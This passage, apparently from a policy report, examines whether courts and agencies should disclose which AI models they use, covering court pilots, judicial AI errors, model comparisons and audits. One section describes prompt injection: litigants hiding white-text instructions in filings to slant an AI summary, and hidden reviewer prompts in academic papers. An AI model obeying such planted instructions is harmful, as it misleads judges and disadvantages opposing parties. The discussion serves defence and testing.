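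Suppliers also worried about publicity. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that competitors could use freedom-of-information law to obtain whatever it told a government. A supplier that expects publication may disclose less to the agency itself, which supports the argument for giving some details only to the buyer or an auditor. But suppliers most wanted to protect their prompts, their internal rules and the ways they had adapted a model. These are part of the configuration, and a company can keep them secret while still disclosing that its product uses GPT-4.

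In other cases, according to Kuehnert and colleagues, the suppliers were unable rather than unwilling to provide the information. Many had built their products on models from larger companies and could not find out what data those companies had trained on or on what terms they had licensed it. The same difficulty appears in the British register, where the questions about training data in the record for Assist are answered with a link to Anthropic's website.

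An agency can usually get a model's name by asking its supplier, even when the supplier has never seen the training data and so cannot describe it. A company that sends text to another company's model has to specify which model it wants, so somebody at the company knows the name. The long identifier in GOV.UK Chat's record is the kind of label that software uses for this purpose. The company may not know the exact build if it has asked for the newest version, and a reseller further down the supply chain may know only the product's brand name.

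The study did not score how often suppliers named the underlying model. Its 39 forms came from companies that had chosen to take part in the coalition or wanted to sell to its members, so other suppliers may disclose less. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which gave them good access but made them less independent. Their findings are still fairly critical of the form. The researchers advise governments to use it to start a conversation with a supplier, and to judge quality through independent audits, trials or their own tests.

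Several interviewees suggested replacing some of the open questions with a standard list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". A list with exact versions would also have prevented the confusion in the British records, where one official entered the date of an interface and another wrote "4o".

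## Courts that use AI themselves

The judges in those rulings were reviewing systems that other people had chosen. Some judges now use language models themselves to summarise filings, research the law or draft decisions, and their courts have to decide what to disclose about that use.

A judge must give reasons, so a losing party can check the argument, look up the cases cited and appeal, even if an AI model wrote the first draft. Disclosing the model's name therefore matters less than it does when an agency refuses a request without explanation. But the party cannot tell from the reasons whether the judge formed a view before or after reading the model's draft.

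Judges deliberate in private, which lets them change their minds without pressure from the parties. Prompts and logs could reveal a judge's tentative views about a pending case, so courts have a stronger reason than most agencies to withhold these records. Disclosing the model's name would not reveal those views, because the model is usually the same for every case.

Courts are also harder to check from outside. Judicial independence makes it awkward for a ministry or auditor to inspect how a judge reached a decision, and freedom-of-information law often excludes courts or their case documents. The American federal act does not apply to the courts, and the British one exempts documents that a court holds or creates for a case. California's courts have their own rule, which gives the public access to administrative records such as contracts but not to the papers behind a ruling.

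Suing the judge is not a realistic alternative. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a man's suit alleging that a state judge had let AI decide his case. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide* reports that the court held the judge immune without deciding whether she had used AI. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh wrote that the man's remedy would be an appeal or judicial discipline if he was right. Both are difficult for someone who cannot find out whether the judge used AI.

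### The Learned Hand pilots in California

Learned Hand is a company that sells AI software to courts. Its program reads a case file and produces summaries, research and draft rulings. Two of California's largest courts began testing it in early 2026, on very different scales. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) gives the terms:

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
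|---|---|---|
| Price | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
| Main tasks | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |
| Possible extension | Criminal, family and probate divisions | Undecided |

A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a judge prepares before a hearing. Only about one in a hundred of the Los Angeles court's nearly 600 judicial officers is taking part in the pilot. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, the pilot will run into early 2027 and judges must review and edit the drafts.

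Learned Hand announced the pilot in March, with a statement from the presiding judge that the tool would not replace or compromise judicial decision-making. The announcement named the product but not the models inside it, and did not mention criminal cases. CalMatters reported those details in May, drawing on contracts, emails and court policies, some obtained through public records requests, and on interviews with two Los Angeles judges who did not want to be named. It reported that the tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but gave no versions. When the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the tool in July, in *SB 574* (2026), it cited the CalMatters article for the suppliers' names.

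The contract also allows more uses than many judges knew. It lets the court use the tool for motions to suppress evidence and for motions by convicted people who want their cases reopened. The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, called this his "greatest concern". Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology committee, had only recently learned that the court might use the tool beyond civil cases.

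Neither court would say whether people knew that it had used their cases in testing. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said that judges were testing the tool on motions they had already decided, not on live cases, and that the court was months or years from putting such a tool into use. But the contract permits tests on live cases. The court's chief executive, David Slayton, described judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings, which fits the spokesperson's account only if those drafts were for old motions.

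One of the unnamed judges worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues over lunch that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. The unnamed judge said the tool could produce a tentative decision on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed, and feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

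Testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided can show how often it agrees with judges who have not seen its draft, but not whether seeing the draft would anchor their decisions. To measure anchoring, the court would have to ask several judges to decide the same motion, show the draft to only some of them beforehand, and compare their decisions.

Slayton and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied that the Los Angeles court planned to use the tool for these petitions. The court's spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows it but said nothing had started. Klapper said such a module would need testing for bias and that he was more hesitant about criminal work. But in an email to Riverside's court, he had cited the Racial Justice Act as an example of the laborious work the court might list for the tool. Riverside's executives suggested some criminal matters with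 large paper records, including death penalty petitions. They have since described the pilot as an early trial with no criteria for expanding it.

Klapper's best argument is that a machine's bias is easier to test than a human judge's. This is true, but the company has not published its test results, and the Los Angeles court has explained its criteria only in general terms, such as accurate research and neutral writing. If outsiders knew the versions of the underlying models, they could test them, but they would still lack the company's prompts and verification steps.

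### A disclosure duty for lawyers only

After the CalMatters report, California came close to requiring judges to disclose their use of AI. In June 2026, Senate Bill 574, mainly about lawyers and arbitrators, contained a clause that would have made judges state whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The clause would not have required judges to name the model. An Assembly committee removed it in July.

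The governor signed the bill on 30 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) requires lawyers to tell the court about any use of generative AI in each document they submit. For judges, it only directs California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to publicly review its existing guidance. The committee had described a review every two years, but the final law sets no interval. Judges may therefore use AI to help write rulings without disclosing it.

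There is a case for treating judges differently from lawyers, because a judge's mistakes can be appealed, while a lawyer who cites an invented case misleads a court that has to rely on what lawyers tell it. But an appeal costs money, and a litigant may have less reason to check the citations in a ruling than those in an opponent's brief.

The Los Angeles court has at least become more willing to discuss its pilot. In June its top civil judge, Lawrence Riff, went on a podcast to explain what the tool can and cannot do. The Daily Journal announced the podcast in *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026).

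### Tools named before and after a mistake

Two American federal judges disclosed much less at first. In July 2025, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Wingate's order, which had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools, named people who were not involved in the case and misquoted the law. Neals's opinion, in a securities case, included quotations that were not in the decisions it cited.

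Mississippi asked Wingate to explain the mistakes. He declined and attributed them to clerical error. The public learned the cause in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Wingate replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order, and Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Both said the drafts had gone out before their chambers finished their normal review.

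The errors reached the public because the review was missing, which would have been just as damaging with another tool. That explanation was more useful than the tools' names, though the names let others check whether their own staff used the same products for the same work. The judges' admission that AI was involved was more important than the names, because until then nobody could ask sensible questions about either order. The parties could see that the judges' reasons were wrong, but not why.

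A British tax judge showed that a court can disclose the same information from the start. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall had to decide whether the tax authority should hand over certain documents. He ended his decision with a note that he had used AI to produce it, and named the tool as Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which British judges can use through their own secure system. He wrote that the decision was his own. He had used the tool to summarise the papers, had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them, and had not used it for legal research.

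He also explained that the case suited the tool because it was a procedural dispute he could decide on written arguments, without holding a hearing or judging a witness's honesty. A litigant who disagreed would know to check whether the decision described the papers correctly.

Strictly speaking, none of these judges disclosed which model they used. Copilot Chat, ChatGPT and Perplexity are products, and each can run on different models at different times. Perplexity has offered its users models from several companies. "Learned Hand" is also a product, built on models from three suppliers.

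### What court policies require

California's rules are the most detailed of those below, but they would seldom require a court to disclose how it uses a tool like Learned Hand. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) requires each court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy. The policy must require the court to label any work it gives to the public that "consists entirely of generative AI outputs", and the label must explain how the court used AI and identify the system.

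This duty covers an unedited public notice or a chatbot on the court's website, but not a research memo that only the judge reads or a text that a person has edited. It does not apply to judges' work on their cases. Under a separate standard for that work, judges "should consider" disclosing AI use in material for the public.

The council's model policy of February 2025 had gone further and called for disclosure whenever a substantial portion of a public work came from AI. The task force that drafted the rule first proposed the same test, but dropped it after twelve of the nineteen commenters in a consultation asked for changes to the disclosure provisions. Some wanted judges to disclose every use, others wanted disclosure to be optional, and many asked what "substantial" meant. In its report, which appears with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), the task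 force argued that it was too early to define the word. It also warned that a broad duty to disclose could cause "unjustified mistrust", because readers might take a label to mean that no human was involved, even if the label explained that one was.

The task force had a fair point about trivial uses, since a judge should not have to announce running a grammar checker. But its report treats legal research and drafting whole sections as different kinds of use, so a rule could distinguish them too. The task force also worried about mistrust of AI in general, which is a reason to give readers more detail about what the tool did. It did not argue that identifying a system would endanger security, and its own rule requires courts to identify the system in the cases the rule covers.

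New York's court system, by contrast, adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that limits judges and staff to a published list of approved products, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat and a version of ChatGPT. Plagiarism Today's *New York State Court System Releases AI Policy* (2025) notes that the policy applies only to the court system's employees, not to people who file papers. A litigant can learn from the list which products a judge may use, but the policy gives her no right to know whether the judge used one in her case.

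The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which senior judges revised twice in 2025, asks for less disclosure. Its rationale is that judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and that responsible use of AI is no different. McNall chose to include his note in *Evans*. This rationale may become harder to defend as judges hand larger tasks to AI. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the British government plans to test AI that analyses case material, does legal research and identifies cases ready for trial in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases.

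In Brazil, Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice, adopted in March 2025, lets judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it. But the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. An inspector could therefore find the affected rulings even if no judge had mentioned AI. Courts must also register their AI systems on a national platform, from which the council publishes a catalogue.

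| Place | What a litigant learns about AI use in her own ruling | Must the ruling name the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whatever the judge decides to disclose | No |
| New York | Nothing required, but the list of approved products is public | No |
| England and Wales | Whatever the judge decides to disclose | No |
| Brazil | Whatever the judge decides to disclose, with an internal log and a public catalogue of systems | No |

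### Filings written for a machine to read

Justice Amy Coney Barrett told an audience in May that the Supreme Court "is not using AI because it would be insecure" (Fischer, 2026, *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*). She did not specify the danger, but the obvious one is a leak. The court's drafts can affect markets and elections, and someone gave the press a draft of its abortion ruling in 2022.

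Barrett's remark supports caution about using AI, but does little to support courts that use it without disclosing it. If sending drafts to an outside company is unsafe, it is still unsafe when the court hides the company's name. Her remark was also a disclosure, since she told the public that no AI had written the court's opinions and wanted them to trust that.

Prompt injection is a more direct concern for trial courts, because a model that summarises a motion reads text written by someone who wants to win it. A litigant could hide instructions in a filing, in white letters on a white background or in type too small to notice, asking any AI to stress his arguments or leave out a weakness. The judge would see an ordinary document and a slightly slanted summary. The litigant could succeed just by influencing what a busy judge reads first, whereas a benefit fraudster would need to trigger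 a payment.

People have already tried to influence AI evaluators outside the courts this way. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 academic papers, mostly telling AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment. The latest English guidance warns judges about similar instructions concealed in documents as "white text". There is little public evidence on how often litigants do this, and there would be little even if the practice were common, because a court that does not search for hidden text will find it only by accident.

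Naming the model could make such an attack easier because a litigant could practise on it, although attacks developed on one model often work on others anyway. In the Californian pilots, he would face several models without knowing which one reads the filing and which one checks the summary. He also could not easily practise on the whole system, because Learned Hand sells to courts. Knowing the exact version would help him more than knowing the suppliers' names, so this is one of the more plausible settings in which withholding the version would bring a small security benefit.

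Repeated attempts would reduce that benefit. Most people file few motions in their lives, but a debt collector or a large law firm may file hundreds before the same court. It can compare the rulings with its motions and slowly learn which phrasing works. Swire thought this kind of learning made secrecy less useful, and here it favours the litigants who already have the most experience.

Courts have some unusual defences against hidden text meant to manipulate an AI. A lawyer signs each filing, so an attack can be traced to him, and he risks a fine or his licence. The filing also stays in the court's records, where someone may examine it years later. The opposing side receives the same file and has every reason to look for hidden text if it knows that a machine will read it. Telling the parties that the court uses AI therefore gives someone a reason to check the filings in almost every case.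 Disclosure helps less when one side has no lawyer, and it doesn't help with a prisoner's petition that nobody opposes at first.

The court can also remove most hidden text, without relying on secrecy, by converting each filing into an image so that the software reads only what a person could see on the page. Visible instructions would remain, but a judge or an opponent would probably notice them. Learned Hand says that its tool links each output to its source in the case file and runs several verification checks. Links help a judge confirm what the summary contains, but they are less useful for noticing what it leaves out.

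Lawyers can also adapt their writing to a model without hiding anything. A firm might draft ten versions of a brief, ask a model to summarise each, and file the one with the most favourable summary. This looks more like advocacy than an attack, and lawyers already do something similar with human judges. Fischer reports that Neal Katyal prepared for a Supreme Court case with an AI model trained on 25 years of the court's papers, and that Katyal said it predicted some of the justices' questions "almost verbatim". This can work even if the Supreme Court doesn't use AI. If a trial court does use it, a rich firm can test its briefs on every likely model, while a small firm can afford to test on only one, so publishing the model's name may narrow the gap.

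Courts could measure these risks before deciding what to withhold. Los Angeles, which already has a collection of decided motions, could add hidden instructions to copies of them, run the tool, and count how often the summaries or draft rulings change. Repeating the test with attacks developed on a different model would show how much an attacker gains from knowing which model the court uses. Martin (2026) argues in *An AI Playground for the Courts* for a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test leading models. That environment would suit this experiment because no real litigant's case would depend on the result.

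## Studies of what disclosure achieves

The case for disclosure needs evidence that models differ at the work public bodies give them, and that outsiders can use what they learn about a system. Researchers have compared models on legal questions many times. There are fewer cases in which outsiders achieved something with what a government disclosed, and one of the best documented concerns an older kind of scoring system.

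### Different models on the same cases

One of the widest gaps between models is in their advice on whether to break a contract for a more profitable offer when the other side will be fully compensated. John Rizner and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 answers from five AI systems. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports that on the same facts GPT-5 always advised breaking the contract, while Google's Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All the systems correctly calculated the price at which a breach would be profitable, about $2,001, so the gap may come from how much weight each gave to a promise. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, recommends that lawyers disclose both the models and the prompts they use.

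When Rizner and Krzus told the systems to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 advised a breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5's rate did not change. Applied to the earlier figures, these shifts would shrink the gap between Claude and Gemini from 67 points to about 22. Someone who knew which model was used, but not how it was instructed, could therefore badly misjudge the advice it would give.

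In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, changed the names, and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 20 times each which side should win. Two models disagreed 21% to 30% of the time, depending on the pair.

Some of that disagreement is chance, because each model's answers to the same question also varied. Claude gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini on 50.4%, even with settings chosen to minimize this variation.

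Suppose one model favours a claimant in 70% of runs and another does so in 30%. If each model runs once, they will disagree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Two runs of the same model would already disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so using different models adds only 16 percentage points to the chance of disagreement.

The claimant could not tell from the reasons she receives that the same model might have given the opposite answer. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; they differed only in the weight they gave each argument. The claimant would have to run her case many times on the same version of the model to discover that the two outcomes were almost equally likely.

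Disclosing only the supplier's name would not be enough, because models from the same company can differ greatly. OpenAI's o1 contradicted itself on 14 of 50 questions (28%), clearly less often than the company's GPT-4o. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models write arguments for both sides of 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, then asked other models to decide who should win. The biggest gap in persuasiveness was usually between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

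Suttle and Lillis mainly studied how far an AI judge favours the better advocate. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won half the time if the quality of argument made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 63% of the time before GPT-5 nano and about 90% of the time before DeepSeek's chat model. Someone with a poor lawyer, or none, therefore has an interest in knowing which model is judging her case. But the lower figure is not necessarily better. Suttle and Lillis suspect that GPT-5 nano was partly answering at random, or according to which side's arguments came first.

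Different models can also produce different policies. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked eight models which of two homeless households should get scarce longer-term housing. In one test, the models were given only a forecast of how likely each household was to need help again. Seven mostly favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk one 94% of the time. A city that switched from GPT-3.5 to one of the others could reverse its housing priorities without any official deciding to.

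Pokharel and colleagues then had two small models each rank real households in St. Louis twice, based on the households' questionnaires. The agreement between a model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Naming a model this inconsistent would tell a household almost nothing about its chances. They used small models because the records could not leave their own computers, and larger models may be more consistent.

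Minor changes to the input can also change the result. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and worded each question in nine ways, for example by asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". The answers varied with the wording as well as with the model's family and size. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied details of Chinese court cases instead and reported an average inconsistency of over 15% across 15 models.

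Other experiments found much more agreement among models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) examined how to fill gaps in contracts and found that people disagreed with one another far more than models did, even when the models came from different families and had different prompts. Eric Posner, a law professor, tested judges and AI models on a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency.

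Models agree most when they only have to find something in a text. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used a large and a smaller model to classify Canadian refugee rulings. The models disagreed about the outcome in one of 555 cases. They agreed 91% of the time on whether the person had claimed asylum in time, and most of their disagreements were over borderline cases.

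Knowing which model an agency uses therefore matters more when the task requires judgment than when the answer is stated in the text. Summarizing falls somewhere in between, because the model has to choose what to leave out. None of these experiments compared different models' summaries of the same file, which would matter most for the Home Office's asylum interviews or the Los Angeles court's motions. An agency could run this comparison cheaply on its own old files.

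### Errors that different models share

Naming a faulty model is most useful if other models do not have the same fault, but they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they guessed independently. On average they did so 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

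Different models can make the same mistakes, which limits how useful a register is after someone discovers a fault. A search for the faulty model would find the offices that run it but miss offices where a different model makes the same mistake. Similarly, a government with five suppliers may depend less on any one company and still make many of the same errors everywhere.

Using one model everywhere is riskier still. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, an applicant would have about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of getting no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random, around 20% of applicants got none. If every employer used the same ranking, 75% would get none, however many employers there were.

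Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake. Sharing a model also had a benefit in the simulation. When each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. This benefit would not extend to welfare offices, which do not compete for claimants, but the risk might, because a person wrongly refused by one office could meet the same error at the next. A list of the models each office uses would at least show where a second application is unlikely to get an independent assessment.

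### Services that run a different model from the one advertised

A register entry may be wrong even if the official who wrote it was careful. Companies that rent out models can change them to save money, for example by storing their parameters less precisely. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released.

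The test checks whether texts from two different collections are as similar as texts from the same collection. Suppose two texts from Meta's own version match at 20 positions on average, as do two texts from the rented service, but one text from each matches at only 14. The difference is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If both collections came from the same model, the difference would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be chance, the tester shuffles the texts into two new piles many times and counts how often a difference that large appears. Each of the checks on commercial services cost less than a dollar.

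A positive result does not prove fraud, because the company may have made a technical mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise counts unintentional changes as model substitution. But some of the services differed more from Meta's version than an entirely different model would have. Resellers that offer several suppliers' models through one connection add another risk. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades and model switches at such companies.

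According to the same paper, a reseller may divert only some requests. If it sends 5% of them to a cheaper model, there is a 36% chance that none of a customer's 20 test requests will be diverted. These findings do not show that the large cloud companies named in the British register have substituted a model, but they do suggest that agencies should test what they receive rather than rely on the invoice.

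Outsiders can check a published model name, at least for a public chatbot. Gao and colleagues could find the eleven discrepancies only because each service had named the model it was supposed to be running. This is a reason to publish names, although defenders of secrecy could argue that an unreliable name is hardly worth publishing.

### What the Rotterdam files let outsiders test

The investigation of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system shows how much outsiders can learn when they get nearly all the information about a system. The city gave each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials considered when deciding whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes a program that used hundreds of details about each person, including address, mental health history and hobbies. Some people with high scores only had to show documents.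 Others had home visits in which, according to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years looking for a system it could test. It made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for the code, the training data and the model file, which contains what the program has learned. With the magazine WIRED, it eventually obtained all three from Rotterdam. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, reports that the city's officials sent key information by accident and that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

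With a model file, an outsider can enter a made-up person, change one fact and calculate the new score. With the training data, the outsider can also see whom the program learned from. The reporters rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender, according to a story from the series that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. They also found basic flaws that made it inaccurate. Rotterdam told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

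This is strong evidence that detailed disclosure can reveal serious faults, but weaker evidence that publicity is needed to stop them, because Rotterdam had already paused the system in 2021. According to another story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The auditors' warning was enough for the city to act. The reporters later showed that the scores were in fact discriminatory and explained publicly how they knew.

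Knowing only the model's name would have allowed almost none of this. The consultancy Accenture built the model for the city. *rotterdam risk scores* identifies it as a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, a common technique that adds up the results of many small yes-or-no rules. Knowing who built the model and which technique it uses is not enough to calculate a score.

Partial access to a system limits what outsiders can learn about it. Illingworth's mock asylum interview could not show how often the Home Office's real summaries are wrong, and the only error rate comes from the ministry's own pilot. But outsiders can sometimes find errors without seeing the code, as Civio did with Spain's BOSCO program.

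The Rotterdam files also show why full publication can be a bad idea. Training data about welfare recipients may reveal their illnesses and debts, and deleting the names may not keep the recipients anonymous. An auditor or a vetted researcher could run the same tests without the data leaving the city.

### Tracing who uses a disputed model

Two American measures against Anthropic in 2026 tested whether the public could tell which offices lose a model when a government restricts it. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, reports that three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed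 within 180 days, by 2 September.

The courts disagreed about the label. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California found on 28 August that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks.

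The other measure did not last as long. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

People outside government could not find out all the public services these measures affected. They learned of the State Department's switch to GPT-4.1 from journalists. The federal inventory is yearly, so it could miss a 19-day withdrawal, and the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory.

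The British register would have been more helpful. Its records for GOV.UK Chat and Assist named versions of Claude from 2025. Anthropic had released more advanced models by June 2026, so a reader could work out that the withdrawal covered neither tool, provided the records were up to date. If the register had named only the supplier, the reader could not have ruled out either tool. A litigant in Los Angeles could not tell whether the court's new tool had lost a model, because press reports named the tool's suppliers but not the model versions.

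The government did not need a public list to carry out either measure, because it could give orders to its own offices and contractors. The court rulings did not concern wrong answers Claude had given the public, so there may have been few decisions to reopen. These events show that outsiders could not have traced a faulty model through the American government, but not that this harmed anyone.

### The Minab strike

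Knowing which model an institution used does not establish whether the model contributed to a harm. During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Citing American officials, press reports including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

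It is still unknown whether Claude had any part in the strike. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

In this case the public already knows the model's probable name, but the name does not answer the question. An investigator would need records of that strike showing whether anyone used Claude to select or check the target, what information it received, what it produced and what the officers did with the result. A military has good reasons not to publish such records during a war, but those reasons do not apply to showing them to a court or an independent inquiry. Without such an inquiry, neither Claude's critics nor its defenders can establish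 what happened.

### Disclosure and trust

Governments often hope that openness will make people trust their systems. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud, and he varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the authority explained the decision. Explanations did more for trust than access did, and to some extent they also raised trust in the official involved. But the effects differed between the two scenarios. Naming a model in a register is closer to giving access than to explaining a decision, so it would probably do little for trust by itself.

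Admitting to the use of AI can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed this than in those who didn't, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. This supports the Californian task force's worry that labels on court documents would cause mistrust. However, trust fell further when someone else exposed the use, which is how the public learned about the two federal judges' AI errors. The experiments tested the effect of admitting to AI use, so they give an agency that has already done so no reason to withhold the model's name.

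Most people may never read a register. Before Britain designed its own, the research company BritainThinks spent three weeks discussing the idea with 36 members of the public. The participants wanted a short explanation of what an algorithm does and who to ask about it, and expected experts and journalists to use the technical detail.

Trust is a poor measure of whether disclosure is justified, because some systems do not deserve to be trusted. An agency can raise trust with a false but reassuring explanation, and publishing honest test results for a bad system should lower it.

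A better experiment would test whether disclosure helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Suppose that without disclosure, 60% of participants trust an accurate benefits system and 60% trust a faulty one. With disclosure, 65% trust the accurate system and 30% trust the faulty one. Researchers who measured only average trust would see it fall from 60% to 47.5% and conclude that disclosure had failed, even though participants now judge both systems more accurately.

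## Rules for what to publish, what to show only to auditors and what to withhold

The right level of disclosure varies by item. Publishing the weights in a poverty score can ruin the score, but naming the model behind a public chatbot gives a determined attacker little that he could not learn in a few messages. Most existing proposals set one level of openness for a whole system, so each works well for some items and badly for others.

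### Four existing proposals

The simplest proposal is to publish everything. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* suggests that governments buy only open-source algorithms for sentencing, so that anyone could inspect the code, the weight of each variable and the anonymised training data. Under this rule, Eric Loomis could have seen the formula used in his Wisconsin case. The rule would not work for a rented language model, because the supplier keeps the code and the weights.

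Published code also helps only if someone competent examines it. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in security code that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public and thousands of experts worked with it, but nobody noticed the flaw for two and a half years. A welfare office's scoring program would attract far fewer readers. The example shows that publication doesn't guarantee review, though it doesn't show that secret code would have been safer.

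Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability. It is insufficient partly because the code of a system that learns from data reveals the learning method but not the rule it learned. An agency may also change the rule before anyone has analysed the published version. Someone picked for a tax audit still cannot tell whether she was selected by the published rule or by an official.

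Some researchers argue that an agency doesn't need to publish a secret rule because it can prove some things about the rule without revealing it. One method, a cryptographic commitment, works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a benefits agency checks every claim that scores above 70. Before the year begins, it writes the scoring rule and the threshold in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It publishes only the code. The random string stops outsiders from finding the threshold by trying every possible value until one produces the published code. An auditor who later sees the file can repeat the calculation, and if the codes match, the agency has not changed the file. The auditor can then rescore old claims to check that the agency applied the rule.

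This method can show that an agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone, though Kroll and his co-authors acknowledge that the rule may still be bad policy. The method works better for fixed scoring formulas than for language models rented from a supplier. An agency can commit to its own prompts, but it has no copy of the supplier's model to run through the hash function, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

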